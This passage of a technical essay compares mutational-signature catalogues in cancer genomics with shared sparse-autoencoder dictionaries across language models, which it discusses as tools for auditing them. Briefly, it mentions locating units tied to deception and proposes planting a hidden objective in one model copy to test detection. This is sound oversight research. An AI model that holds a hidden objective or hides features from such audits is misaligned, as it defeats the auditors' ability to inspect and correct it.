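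The two schemes have almost the same number of types, so the dispute is about which indels to divide more finely. The 89-type scheme makes finer distinctions among one-base changes, which make up most indels, and coarser ones among long indels, which are rare. Its best support comes from the cell experiments, because Koh and colleagues knew the cause of each change in advance. They did not know the causes of the 27 new signatures from tumours in advance.

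Once a laboratory has pooled two kinds of indel into one count, nobody can separate them without the original sequencing data. Similarly, if the coordinates used to describe language models merge two features that an auditor needs to distinguish, better labels or more careful fitting won't recover the difference.

### How SharedSAE builds a common dictionary

SharedSAE uses its 32,768 numbered latents as the common coordinates. Each model has its own encoder, which turns activations into latents, and its own decoder, which turns latents back into activations.

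Before training, the method finds points in the text where it can compare all four models. It moves through the four token sequences in parallel, keeping a window of one or more tokens open in each. If the windows contain different text, it repeatedly extends whichever is shortest until all four match, ignoring case and spacing. For example, if one model has the token "1989" and another has "198" followed by "9", the second model's window grows by one token. The method then saves each model's activation vector at the last token of its window, because by then the model has processed all the text in the window.

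On English educational web pages, 93% of the matches needed only one token from each model. The procedure failed partway through nine of about 11,500 passages. Seven contained scripts such as Khmer, whose characters some tokenizers split into individual bytes, and the other two contained long strings of digits. Ognev and colleagues collected four million matched positions this way, reading each model at about 85% of its depth.

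Let xₘ be the activation vector of model m at one matched position. Its encoder computes a value for every latent:

aₘ = max(0, Wₘ(xₘ − bₘ) + cₘ)

Here Wₘ is a matrix with one row per latent, and bₘ and cₘ are constant vectors. So far this is an ordinary SAE for each model. The models become linked when the method chooses which latents to keep. It adds up the models' values, after dividing each model's list by its length, and keeps the k = 128 latents with the largest totals:

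I = the k latents with the largest values of a₁/|a₁| + a₂/|a₂| + a₃/|a₃| + a₄/|a₄|

Ognev and colleagues call each term a vote. An example with two models, three latents and k = 1 shows why the division is necessary. Suppose the first model's values are (2, 1, 0) and the second's are (0, 300, 400). The plain sum is (2, 301, 400), which selects latent 3 even though the first model doesn't use it. Dividing each vector by its length first gives (0.89, 0.45, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Their sum is (0.89, 1.05, 0.8), which selects latent 2, a latent that both models use. In a trial without the division, Gemma accounted for 93% of the total vote and two of the other models for almost none.

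The division affects only the choice of latents. Each model keeps its original values for the chosen latents, and its decoder rebuilds the activation vector from them:

x̂ₘ = bₘ + the sum over i in I of aₘᵢ dₘᵢ

where dₘᵢ is model m's direction for latent i. Each latent thus has four directions, one per model. A mutational signature such as SBS4 has a single profile that applies to every tumour, whereas an entry in SharedSAE is a number that links directions in different spaces. Latent 8319 of an early version, for example, activates on the word "free" in all four models.

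Choosing the same latents doesn't guarantee that latent 8319 means the same thing everywhere, so the training also requires each model's values to work in the other models' decoders. To rebuild model n's activations from model m's values, the method computes

x̂ₙ from m = bₙ + (sₙ / sₘ) × the sum over i in I of aₘᵢ dₙᵢ

where sₘ and sₙ are the lengths of the two models' encoder outputs before the maximum is taken. Their ratio corrects for the difference in scale, and without it the reconstruction failed completely. An auditor running only model m would not know sₙ, so Ognev and colleagues also tested a fixed scale for each model, which was somewhat less accurate. Training minimises the average error when models rebuild their own activations plus the average error when they rebuild each other's, with a small extra term that brings unused latents back into use.

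If training always used all four models together to select latents, the dictionary would work only when all four were running, but an auditor will usually have just one model to examine. So on half of the training steps, a single randomly chosen model determines the latents used for all four. When Gemma alone was used to select latents, its reconstruction score was 0.155 in a trial without these steps and 0.727 with them.

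### What the four models share

Ognev and colleagues compared SharedSAE with a dedicated SAE of the same size for each model. They measured explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the squared error from always guessing the average activation vector. With latents selected separately for each model, SharedSAE explained 0.803 of the variance on average, which is 96.6% of the 0.831 explained by the dedicated SAEs. Running the models on the reconstructed activations gave a similar result, with very little extra loss in predicting the next token.

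They also retrained two earlier shared dictionaries, USAE and SPARC, on the same text. Both were originally developed for image models or for mixtures of images and text. USAE draws one model at random for each batch, encodes its activations, and trains every model's decoder on the result. SPARC selects latents from the sum of all the models' values, as SharedSAE does, but it doesn't balance each model's contribution to the sum or train the models to select latents from their own values alone.

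| System | Explained variance | Prediction recovered | Median correlation between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.831 | 0.963 | 0.43 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.957 | 0.79 |
| USAE | 0.760 | 0.925 | 0.00 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.770 | 0.00 |

"Prediction recovered" runs from 0, if the reconstruction is no better for predicting the next token than the average vector, to 1, if it is as good as the real activations. The last column shows how well each latent's activations in one model correlate with its activations in another when latents are selected separately for each model. For the dedicated SAEs, each latent is paired with its best match in the other SAE. Two SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds reached only 0.77 by this method, which is about how well SharedSAE's latents agree across four models.

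The zeros exaggerate the weakness of the older methods, partly because Ognev and colleagues took them from shorter training runs than the other columns. In SPARC, Gemma used about 7,700 latents while OLMo-2 used about 31,000, so rarely used latents on which two of the other models disagreed dominated the median correlation between them. Among the latents that Gemma used, correlations were around 0.75. SPARC seems to have learned a real but much smaller common vocabulary.

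Clear labels were harder to get than agreement between models. Ognev and colleagues sampled 100 latents, had a language model write one description for each, and scored the descriptions in every model with FADE, an automatic test. Only 10.6% of the description-model pairs reached 0.9 out of 1 for clarity, which measures whether a description is specific and unambiguous. The dedicated SAEs did no better (4.1% to 10.2%), so sharing the dictionary didn't cause the problem.

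The clear descriptions transferred fairly well. For 17.2% of latents, the description reached a clarity of 0.9 in at least one model, and these descriptions averaged 0.85 across all the models. That average is slightly inflated because it includes the scores that qualified them. In a separate test, descriptions were written for each model from its own strongest activations, and for 88 of 90 latents they named the same concept in all four models. This is close to a best case, because Ognev and colleagues had picked the candidates from latents that were widely used and strongly correlated. Only 15 of the 90 represented abstract topics or patterns of discourse, which is the level at which an auditor would look for something like deception.

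To search for abstract latents directly, they took 13 families of concepts from earlier research and wrote eight pairs of texts for each, with the concept present in only one text of each pair. A latent qualified only if it responded in all four models and its strongest activations on new text also fitted the concept. Most candidates failed, often because they responded to a related topic instead. The latents that qualified included some for positive appraisal, in both English and French, and for claims hedged with words such as "perhaps".

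The evidence on causal role is weaker. Ognev and colleagues gave each labelled latent one score for how well it detects its subject in the input and another for how well it produces that subject in the output. Between pairs of models, the input scores correlated at 0.52 on average and the output scores at 0.48. So a latent that strongly affects one model's output tends to do the same in another, with many exceptions.

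They also added each latent's direction to the activations and recorded the 30 tokens whose probability rose most. The typical overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched latents. This somewhat understates the agreement, because the test counted equivalent words in different languages as different. For example, a latent for geological layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and the equivalent Chinese words in Qwen3. When they added the directions at greater strength, latents for broad topics changed what every model wrote about, but latents for the names of months did not in any model.

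### Attaching a model to a finished dictionary

Retraining the catalogue for every new model would make its identifiers unstable, so SharedSAE trains only a new encoder and decoder and freezes everything else. It runs the new model on the same passages and maps its tokens onto the existing text windows. The original models jointly determine which latents should be active at each position, except on half of the training steps, when the new model alone determines them. One of these runs took about 45 minutes on a single graphics processor.

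Ognev and colleagues tested this by training the dictionary on three models and attaching the fourth. For every held-out model, the dictionary explained about 97% or 98% as much variance as the model's dedicated SAE. They also compared two ways of attaching a model to the same dictionary that require fewer resources.

| How the new model joins | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|
| New encoder and decoder | 0.984 | 0.972 |
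| New decoder only | 0.795 | 0.881 |
| Linear map into an existing model | 0.692 | 0.670 |

The numbers are fractions of a dedicated SAE's score. Qwen3.5-2B is a harder case than Gemma because most of its layers use a different form of attention than the original four models. When training never used Qwen to select latents, its score was less than half that of its dedicated SAE.

Wu and Che use the decoder-only method for their reference feature atlas. An existing reference model processes the text and supplies the latent activations, and the new decoder predicts the new model's activations from them. The auditor therefore has to run the reference model alongside the model being audited. An active latent directly shows only what the reference model represents, so Wu and Che require further evidence.

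The linear map comes from Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*. They start with an SAE that already has labels, trained on Gemma 2 2B, and run the same half a million passages through that model and a new one. For each passage and each unit, they keep only the highest activation, which avoids having to match tokens but discards where in the passage it occurred. This gives a table A for the new model and a table C for the labelled latents, each with one row per passage. They then look for the matrix T that minimises

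|A − C Tᵀ|², subject to T Tᵀ = 1

where 1 is the identity matrix. The condition restricts T to something like a rotation, which keeps distances and angles intact and prevents the fit from exploiting accidents in the data. Row j of T describes unit j of the new model in terms of the labelled latents. To find a concept, an auditor marks the relevant latents and ranks the new model's units by how closely their rows match. In one example, a query built from latents about secrets and deception led to two relevant units in the twelfth layer of a Llama model.

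Puri and colleagues took 100 random latents and tested whether the map preserved which passages activated each one most strongly. Average precision was between 0.36 and 0.49, where a perfect ranking would score 1 and chance would score 0.046. On 454 Llama units that already had reliable descriptions, the correct unit nearly always ranked first. The method is thus better at finding a well-defined unit than at reproducing a latent's full behaviour. Ognev and colleagues' comparison also puts it at a disadvantage, because it scores reconstruction after mapping to another model and back, whereas Puri and colleagues designed the map for searching and steering. The method needs no new dictionary or joint training, but its coordinates all come from one model, so it cannot represent a feature missing from Gemma 2 2B's dictionary.

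### Other common coordinates

Latents are not the only possible meeting point. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (August 2026) connects models through a shared space of 3,072 dimensions in which ordinary, non-sparse vectors represent the text. Model m's activations enter it through

zₘ = Φ(Aₘ Nₘ(xₘ))

where Nₘ puts the activations on a standard scale and reduces the correlations between their entries, Aₘ is a matrix specific to the model, and Φ is a small network that all the models share. A matching path leads back out. Training rewards accurate reconstruction within and between models, and also pulls together the vectors of different models for the same text. To add a model, one freezes the rest and fits its two matrices so that its vectors land near the average position of the original models' vectors. For OLMo-2-7B, 10,000 matched positions were enough.

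The advantage of this design is that other tools can use the same space. A single probe (a simple classifier) trained on the four original models ranked harmful requests above harmless ones 97% of the time in OLMo, which it was not trained on. One SAE trained on the shared space also worked for all five models. On the same text, the 32 active latents of any two models had a Jaccard overlap (the number active in both divided by the number active in either) of about 0.6, which means they shared roughly 24. SharedSAE's figures work out to about 0.44 for a pair of models, but the two results are hard to compare because SharedSAE used 128 active latents and different models.

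Replacing the models' activations with the shared SAE's reconstruction raised their prediction error two to six times as much as using a separate SAE for each model. Errors can also be confined to a single subject. When the researchers translated OLMo's activations into another model's so that a natural language autoencoder could describe them, a classifier using the descriptions recognised eight of nine text categories at least 86% of the time, but recognised the ninth, the sentiment of a review, only 6% of the time. A probe in the shared space could still identify sentiment, so the information was lost somewhere between that space and the written description. An auditor who looked only at the average accuracy of 85% would have missed this failure.

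The more serious limitation is that five of the nine candidate models failed the screening, and a public catalogue couldn't leave out half the models auditors want to examine. The researchers fitted a linear map from each candidate to a Llama model and tested whether the map could pick out the matching text from 4,096 options. Four models succeeded at least 98% of the time, while the other five, including Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B, succeeded less than 5% of the time. SharedSAE included the smaller Gemma-3-1B without difficulty, but the two projects read their models at different depths and fitted different kinds of map. It therefore isn't clear whether the rejected models organise information differently or whether the screening method failed on them.

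A third design gives up on describing everything in common terms. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) splits each model's activations into a shared part and a private part:

xₘ ≈ (g × a) D + ((1 − g) × a) Pₘ

Here xₘ is the model's activation vector after a fixed random projection to a common width, and a is its list of latent activations, which one encoder computes for all the models. D is a dictionary common to all the models, and Pₘ is a dictionary for model m alone. The gate g gives each latent a number between 0 and 1, and training pushes that number towards 0 or 1, so most latents end up either shared or private. The paper's criticism of USAE and SPARC is that they share only the numbering of their latents, since each model keeps its own directions. The same is true of SharedSAE. The directions in D, by contrast,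 are common to all the models, as a signature's profile is common to all tumours.

An auditor deciding whether a behaviour is widespread or peculiar to one model would naturally look in the private dictionary, but so far the evidence comes only from image models. Across three of them, the shared dictionary explained 0.54 of the variance, and adding the private ones raised this to 0.60, compared with 0.71 for a separate SAE on each model. For CLIP, which was not part of the original training, the shared dictionary explained about half of the variance and the total reached 0.83, so the private dictionary accounted for much of the description. The division between shared and private features also depends on a setting that controls how strongly training pushes the gate towards 0 or 1, and the paper gives no principled way to choose it.

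### Whether joint training creates the sharing

Training rewards SharedSAE for using the same latents at similar strengths in every model, and the evaluation then measures whether it does. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training directly optimises two of their three criteria, so the sharing might come from the method rather than the models.

Suppose one model, trained on its own, divides bad weather into rain and snow, while another divides it into wet and cold. Both contain enough information to determine whether it is raining, so joint training could teach both encoders to compute a "rain" latent. That latent would agree perfectly across the models even though the second model had no separate feature for rain. Joint training would have imposed the first model's division on the second.

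Part of the agreement comes from the training. In an early version, removing the requirement to rebuild other models' activations lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70 and halved the overlap in the passages that activated each latent most. The models still rebuilt their own activations about as well as before, so dictionaries can fit each model about equally well and agree much less. Training still favoured agreement even in the trial that gave 0.70, because latents were still selected jointly across the models.

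However, training can't create information that isn't there. Ognev and colleagues used one model alone to select latents on new text, passed their values through a second model's decoder with a fixed scale, and ran the second model on the result. This recovered 92% to 96% of the second model's ability to predict the next token, compared with 95% to 97% using its own latents. That would be impossible unless the first model's activations contained most of the information the second model needed at that point. Some of this shared information is just the text both models have read, but the result still rules out the simplest version of the objection, that the agreement is only an artifact of the scoring.

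Their main reply is that labels transfer even though the latents were never trained to have the same meaning. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the labels come from the text on which a latent activates. If training makes a latent activate on the same text in every model, a label that fits one model will tend to fit the others. The attachment experiments are better evidence, because the dictionary was complete before the new models were attached. One of these models, Hunyuan-1.8B, came from an unrelated laboratory and still matched the quality of its own dedicated SAE. But attaching a model means training its encoder to activate the same latents as the original models, so the experiment shows that the new model contains the information needed to follow the existing scheme, as the second weather model did.

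Two further checks depend less on that training. On Wikipedia articles, which SharedSAE had not been trained on, the median correlation fell only from 0.79 to 0.72, so the agreement isn't specific to one collection of text. Ognev and colleagues also compared how the latents' directions are arranged in different models, which doesn't involve the choice of latents. The score was 0.34, on a measure like the SVCCA scores reported by Lan and colleagues, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs. They describe this as weaker than their other evidence, and it is probably the fairest indication of how much structure the models had in common before anyone trained them to agree.

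Imposed coordinates can still be useful. Geneticists impose the indel types on every tumour, and the types work because every laboratory applies the same rules. For audits, the risk is that the coordinates hide a difference between models, as the 83 types hid the effects of failed mismatch repair. SharedSAE's training could cause this because only 128 latents can be active at a time, and a latent that helps a single model takes the place of one that could have reduced the error for all four.

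Ognev and colleagues carefully searched the latents that seemed to belong to one model and confirmed that only 24 did, or 0.07% of the dictionary. Of these, 21 belonged to Gemma. This could mean that the models have almost nothing of their own. It could equally mean that the training left little room for anything that wasn't shared, in which case whatever is peculiar to a model would end up in the residual, the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

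Ognev and colleagues simulated the extreme cases by planting 512 known concepts in three artificial models. The shared dictionary recovered the concepts as well as separate dictionaries did, while recovery collapsed in a control without sharing. An auditor's case lies in between, because the models have nearly everything in common but one also has a hidden objective. Koh and colleagues created cells with known defects and checked whether each set of types could tell them apart, an approach that would suit this case well. Researchers could train a known objective into one copy of a model, attach both copies to the same dictionary, and check whether the difference appears in the shared latents or only in the residual.

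## Deciding how many entries there are

Once maintainers have common coordinates, they have to decide how many entries the catalogue should hold. They can't read this number off the data, because a factorisation returns as many signatures as it is set to find, whether that is four or six. The choice determines whether two processes share an entry or get one each, and whether some entries describe only noise.

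### How geneticists choose the number of signatures

Goodness of fit alone can't determine the number of signatures, which geneticists often write as k. Each extra signature gives the software more freedom and so improves the fit, even if it only describes noise. In 2013, Alexandrov and colleagues therefore also tested whether the same signatures return when the data change slightly.

For a given k, their software first resamples every tumour by drawing as many mutations as the tumour had, using the observed proportions as probabilities. A tumour with the counts (85, 50, 15) might become (81, 55, 14). The software then factorises the resampled table from a random starting point and stores the k signatures. After 400 or 500 repetitions, it sorts all the stored signatures into k clusters by cosine similarity and reports the average of each cluster as a signature.

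If resampling hardly matters, the clusters will be tight and far apart. The silhouette value measures this for each stored signature:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the signature's average distance from the others in its cluster, b is its average distance from those in the nearest other cluster, and distance means 1 minus cosine similarity. With a = 0.02 and b = 0.40, s is 0.95. The solution's stability is the average of s over all the signatures. The software records this and the reconstruction error, which is how far S × E is from the real counts, then repeats the whole process for the next k. The invented figures below show how an analyst reads the results.

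| k | Stability | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.93 | 5% |
| 6 | 0.61 | 4.5% |

An analyst would choose five signatures. Adding the fifth nearly halves the error with little loss of stability. Adding a sixth reduces the error by only half a percentage point, and repeated runs no longer reliably recover the same signatures.

In the simulation with ten known signatures, the solutions were stable for every k from two to ten, and the error stopped falling after ten. In 21 real breast cancers, the method found only four signatures where an earlier analysis had found five, because one of the five had mostly merged with a similar one. Alexandrov and colleagues concluded that 21 genomes were too few to identify the fifth signature accurately, not that the signature wasn't real.

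The chosen k is therefore the number of signatures that a particular dataset can support. In the 2013 simulations, researchers needed about 100 genomes to recover 15 signatures and at least 200 to recover 20. The number of mutation types also matters. When Alexandrov and colleagues used two neighbouring bases on each side, which gives 1,536 types, the same 21 genomes supported only three signatures, because the mutations were spread over more types. Bayati, Rabiee and colleagues (2020), in *CANCERSIGN*, found nine signatures in whole genomes from breast cancers, five in exomes (the roughly 1% of the genome that codes for proteins) and ten when they pooled the two, although sequencing less of the genome doesn't change how many causes the cancer has.

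Stability also can't separate causes that always act together. Tobacco smoke contains about 60 chemicals that damage DNA, and each may have its own signature. Alexandrov and colleagues point out that if every smoker in a study used the same brand, the method would extract one combined signature. That signature would presumably return in every repetition, and the stability score would not show that it had 60 causes.

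Islam, Díaz-Gay and colleagues (2022), in *Uncovering novel mutational signatures by de novo extraction with SigProfilerExtractor*, turned the procedure into a fixed rule. By default, their program tries every k from 1 to 25 and factorises the table 100 times for each. For whole genomes, it counts a solution as stable if the average stability is above 0.80 and no single signature falls below 0.20. It then finds the stable solution with the most signatures and chooses the smallest stable solution that reconstructs the tumours about as well. In the invented table, k = 6 fails on stability, and k = 4 would replace k = 5 only if the increase in error were not statistically significant.

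This rule tends to undercount signatures. On 1,000 simulated genomes built from 30 signatures, the program found about 23 without noise and about 22 with 10% noise. Across all 20 repetitions at the higher noise level, it reported only three false signatures.

Some researchers still prefer to choose k by eye. *Pan-cancer whole-genome comparison of primary and metastatic solid tumours* ran SigProfilerExtractor on 21 groups of tissues but picked k by inspecting its plots of stability and accuracy. This gave 440 profiles in all, but they don't represent 440 different processes, because the same process can turn up in many tissues.

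### Two programs, one set of tumours

Alexandrov, Kim and colleagues (2020) provide the clearest test of how much the method matters. In *The repertoire of mutational signatures in human cancer*, the study behind much of the current COSMIC list, they analysed the same tumours with two programs. With SigProfiler, a predecessor of SigProfilerExtractor, people chose k by judging stability and accuracy. SignatureAnalyzer chose k automatically by balancing the signatures' fit to the data against the complexity of the solution.

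| Tumours | Share of mutations | SigProfiler | SignatureAnalyzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low mutation burden (94.4% of tumours) | 47% | 31 signatures | 35 signatures |
| Hypermutated (5.6% of tumours) | 53% | 13 more | 25 more |

The programs found nearly the same number of signatures in ordinary tumours. Most of the difference came from the few tumours with enormous numbers of mutations, where SignatureAnalyzer found almost twice as many additional signatures as the other program. In ordinary tumours, the programs' profiles differed mainly for "flat" signatures, which are spread over many mutation types without distinctive peaks. Part of the disagreement may arise because SignatureAnalyzer used the 1,536 finer mutation types.

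Both programs did well on simulated tumours, and usually failed because they had chosen the wrong k. The 2020 study concludes that extraction can't be purely algorithmic. Its researchers also relied on signatures from laboratory experiments, on what is known about DNA repair, and on whether different groupings of tumours gave consistent results.

They gave similar signatures from the two programs the same identifier, and put SigProfiler's results in the main text and SignatureAnalyzer's in the supplementary material. Their stated reasons were brevity and continuity with the previous COSMIC list, which other researchers already used widely, and they didn't argue that 44 was the correct number rather than 60.

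That was a sensible decision for a reference set, but it means the length of the list depends partly on what was convenient for its users. Later tests also gave the shorter list some support. When Islam and colleagues added noise to the simulated genomes with 30 signatures, the number of signatures SignatureAnalyzer reported rose from 26 to 96. Some of its extra signatures in real tumours may therefore have been noise, although simulated noise is only a rough guide to the errors in real sequencing.

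### Bayesian and minimum-volume methods

Some newer programs infer k along with the other unknowns. *mSigHdp* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a model in which every mutation belongs to a cluster and each cluster has a signature. The program repeatedly reassigns mutations to clusters. A mutation usually joins an existing cluster but always has a small chance of starting a new one, so the number of clusters can grow or shrink. After many rounds, the program has many plausible solutions, and it keeps the signatures that appear in at least 90% of them.

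The user no longer sets k directly but still influences it, less visibly, by setting the prior, which controls how readily new clusters form. Liu and colleagues used one setting for substitutions and a stricter one for indels, which they picked by trying several on simulated data. The 90% rule is still attractive because it lets the user accept or reject each signature separately instead of the whole solution.

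On two simulated sets of substitutions, mSigHdp found 89% and 78% of the true signatures, while SigProfilerExtractor found 69% and 39%. mSigHdp's precision was equal or better. Islam and colleagues had earlier ranked SigProfilerExtractor first among 14 programs. Since each program did best in the paper that introduced it, neither ranking should be trusted much until researchers who developed neither program repeat the comparison.

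Liu and colleagues also checked whether SigProfilerExtractor missed signatures because it had chosen too small a k. When they ran it with mSigHdp's larger k on substitutions, it gained an average of 2.2 true signatures and 1.8 false ones. On indels it gained no true signatures and 1.4 false ones. So the larger k helped only a little, and only for substitutions.

The two kinds of method disagree in a similar way on real data. *Sex and smoking bias in the selection of somatic mutations*, a study of human bladder tissue, ran both on the same mutations. The Bayesian method found five signatures, plus a null component, and SigProfilerExtractor found three. Those three resembled the most active of the five, so the disagreement was over the weaker signatures.

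MuSiCal, the program introduced in *Accurate and sensitive mutational signature analysis with MuSiCal*, addresses a different problem, which is that several sets of signatures can fit the data equally well even with the right k. The earlier example used the signatures A = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and B = (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The more extreme pair (0.85, 0.05, 0.1) and (0.05, 0.85, 0.1) can reproduce every mixture of A and B exactly, with no negative exposures. MuSiCal uses minimum-volume factorisation, which penalises the amount of space the signatures enclose and so favours the pair that fits most tightly around the observed tumours. This recovers the true pair if some tumours' mutations come almost entirely from A and others' almost entirely from B.

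The penalty narrows the choice of signatures at each k, but researchers still have to compare different values of k. *Identification and validation of a previously missed mutational signature in colorectal cancer* ran MuSiCal with 1 to 20 signatures and used the solution with 16. It also used a program that doesn't select k automatically, and for that program it took the largest k with an average stability of at least 0.80. SigProfilerExtractor would have looked for a smaller k that fitted about as well, so even researchers who agree on the stability threshold can end up with different lists of signatures.

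### Width, active latents and splitting

Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose two numbers. One is the width, meaning how many latents the dictionary contains. The other is how many latents may be active on each token, which a TopK design fixes directly and the older penalty controls indirectly. (Papers on SAEs usually write k for the number of active latents, which is unrelated to the geneticists' k.)

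Increasing the width often splits a broad latent into several narrower ones. Geneticists see similar splitting when they have more data. The older COSMIC list had a single signature for ultraviolet light, SBS7, which the 2020 study divided into four. Two consist mainly of C>T changes in different sequence contexts and may reflect different kinds of damage. The other two consist mainly of changes to T and may come from rare errors in copying past that damage. Because the four processes share a cause, their activities are closely correlated, and separating them took a large dataset.

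The chemistry of DNA damage gives geneticists a reason to believe this split is real. A split in an SAE may reflect only the width the researcher chose. Templeton and colleagues found a broad San Francisco latent in one of their smaller dictionaries, and a group of latents for particular places, such as Alcatraz and the Golden Gate Bridge, in a larger one. Neither dictionary shows which level of detail the model uses.

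Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a large enough dictionary would give a complete list of indivisible features. First, they moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace existing latents, while others improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction by adding new information, so its dictionary was incomplete. Then they trained an SAE on the directions of another SAE's latents. Many of these latents broke down further. A latent for Einstein, for example, was roughly a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

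Small dictionaries leave out some features, and latents in large ones can still combine several. Leask and colleagues recommend either looking for a different method or choosing the width that suits the task. For a shared catalogue, the second option means the maintainers pick a width by convention, much as the designers of the indel classification settled on 83 types.

Setting the wrong number of active latents can also produce compounds. Suppose a model represents "pet" and "dog" as separate features. A passage about a dog contains both, so an accurate description needs two latents. If the SAE can use only one, a latent that points partway between the two directions reduces the error more than a latent for either feature alone. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that SAEs with too few active latents mix correlated features in this way, and that SAEs with too many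 also mix features. The paper concludes that most commonly used SAEs allow too few active latents.

Researchers had often treated this number as a matter of taste, trading a short description against an accurate one. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right, a wrong setting puts wrong entries in the catalogue. Training more dictionaries with the same setting might not expose the problem, because every run would tend to merge "pet" and "dog". The merged entry could be as stable as the combined signature of 60 tobacco chemicals.

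### The theory of atomic features

These findings make it doubtful that there is any fixed list to find. In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argued that there could be one, and that the instability of SAEs is what one should expect from dictionaries too small to hold all of it. They start from a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis:

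f(x) = z₁(x) a₁ + z₂(x) a₂ + … + z_M(x) a_M

Here f(x) is the model's vector for a text x, each aᵢ is a fixed direction, and zᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i, which is never negative. Only a few features are present in any one text. The equation describes exactly what the model does for every text. An SAE's equation looks similar but only approximates what the model does.

Peng and colleagues prove in their first theorem that this description is essentially unique if the features occur in enough different combinations. No other dictionary can describe every text exactly with fewer active features, and a dictionary with fewer entries would sometimes need at least twice as many active ones. They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree" to replace "tree" and "sidewalk". The word saves space until the person has to describe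 a tree in a field. That takes both "sidewalktree" and another invented word, "nosidewalk", when "tree" alone would have been enough.

Real dictionaries are too small to hold every feature, so the second theorem matters more in practice. It says that a well-trained dictionary of width m will contain feature i whenever

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where pᵢ is the share of training texts in which the feature appears, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all the features less common than the m-th, and C is a constant. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and rarer features qualify. Wider dictionaries should therefore keep the common features and add less common ones.

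The guarantee is fairly weak. If the i-th most common feature appears in a share of texts proportional to 1/i², the guaranteed number of recovered features grows only with the square root of the dictionary's width. Making a dictionary sixteen times as wide therefore guarantees only about four times as many features, though simulated dictionaries did much better. The theorem also assumes that the number of active latents is right and that no two features always occur together, which excludes the case of the single cigarette brand. A separate theorem covers hierarchies, in which a feature such as "dog" never appears without "pet". The theorems have computer-checked proofs, so the doubt is whether real models satisfy the assumptions.

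Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, for uses such as search. They trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 and counted two latents as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, the cut-off that Paulo and Belrose had used.

The first prediction was that many latents in a small dictionary would reappear in every larger one. In the Gemini model, 72.6% of latents in dictionaries of width 4,096 had a match in all five larger dictionaries, as did 69.4% in the Nemotron model. More common latents were more likely to persist. When Peng and colleagues compared activations instead of directions, the figures were 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron.

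The second was that dictionaries trained on different texts would share the features common in both. Among SAEs trained on five collections, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it, 26% to 59% of latents matched between any two. For principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation in data, the figure was at most 15% and usually close to zero. Principal component analysis is an easy baseline to beat, because its components can change a great deal when the data change slightly.

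The third and most surprising prediction, about splitting, is that a general latent should disappear as the dictionary grows and then return. In Peng and colleagues' account, a dictionary with room for only one latent for pets learns a general "pet" latent. With room for two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no latent responds to pets in general. With room for three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately.

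One such case is a latent in the Gemini model for inputs beginning with the letter "a". For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of inputs on which the general "a" latent was active.

| Width | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

At the middle width, narrower latents had taken over most of these inputs. But the largest dictionary also allowed 128 active latents, while the two smaller ones allowed 32. When Peng and colleagues raised the smaller dictionaries' limit to 128, the dip disappeared. The splitting here therefore seems to come mainly from allowing too few active latents, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue. This suggests that maintainers should set that number before they choose a width.

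The theory also offers a reply to Leask and colleagues. It predicts their finding that larger dictionaries add new information. Under the theory, the Einstein latent is a compound that should split into separate latents once the dictionary has enough latents and enough of them can be active. If so, the directions of related latents should become less alike, because they would no longer share a common part. Among the latents for two-letter beginnings, the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 at a width of 32,768 to 0.008 at 131,072. This is only preliminary evidence, because it covers one family of very simple features and the number of active latents also doubled between the two dictionaries.

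Together, the results make it hard to argue that SAE latents are arbitrary, but they give much weaker support for a full list of atoms. About 70% of a 4,096-latent dictionary is some 2,900 latents, or about 2% of the largest dictionary. Most of the other latents in the largest dictionary may also be stable, but testing this would take still larger dictionaries. Between the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries, only about 11,000 latents, roughly 8% of each, had activations that correlated at 0.7 or more. Peng and colleagues have also yet to test the theory on the residual stream of a model that generates text, where an auditor would usually look.

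### Why the choice is harder for models

Geneticists look for fewer than about a hundred substitution signatures in 96 mutation types. Any one extraction usually has far fewer signatures than types, so the data constrain the answer fairly tightly. A dictionary for the Nemotron model with 65,536 latents has sixteen directions for each of the 4,096 dimensions. Without a limit on active latents, each activation vector could be written as a sum of those directions in endless ways. The limit determines which of these sums are allowed, so setting it wrongly does a lot of damage.

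The error curve is also less helpful for language models. In the breast cancer example, a few strong processes explain most of the mutations, and the error levels off once the software has found them. Language has no obvious limit on the number of subjects. If features become steadily rarer, as Peng and colleagues suppose, each increase in width captures a few more of them and the error keeps falling slowly, so no width stands out as the right one.

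The compute required makes this choice harder still. By default, SigProfilerExtractor runs 2,500 factorisations of a table with only 96 rows. It would be impractical to train 2,500 large dictionaries to choose a width, let alone to repeat this for different numbers of active latents. Even Paulo and Belrose's unusually thorough comparison covered only nine seeds, on a small model.

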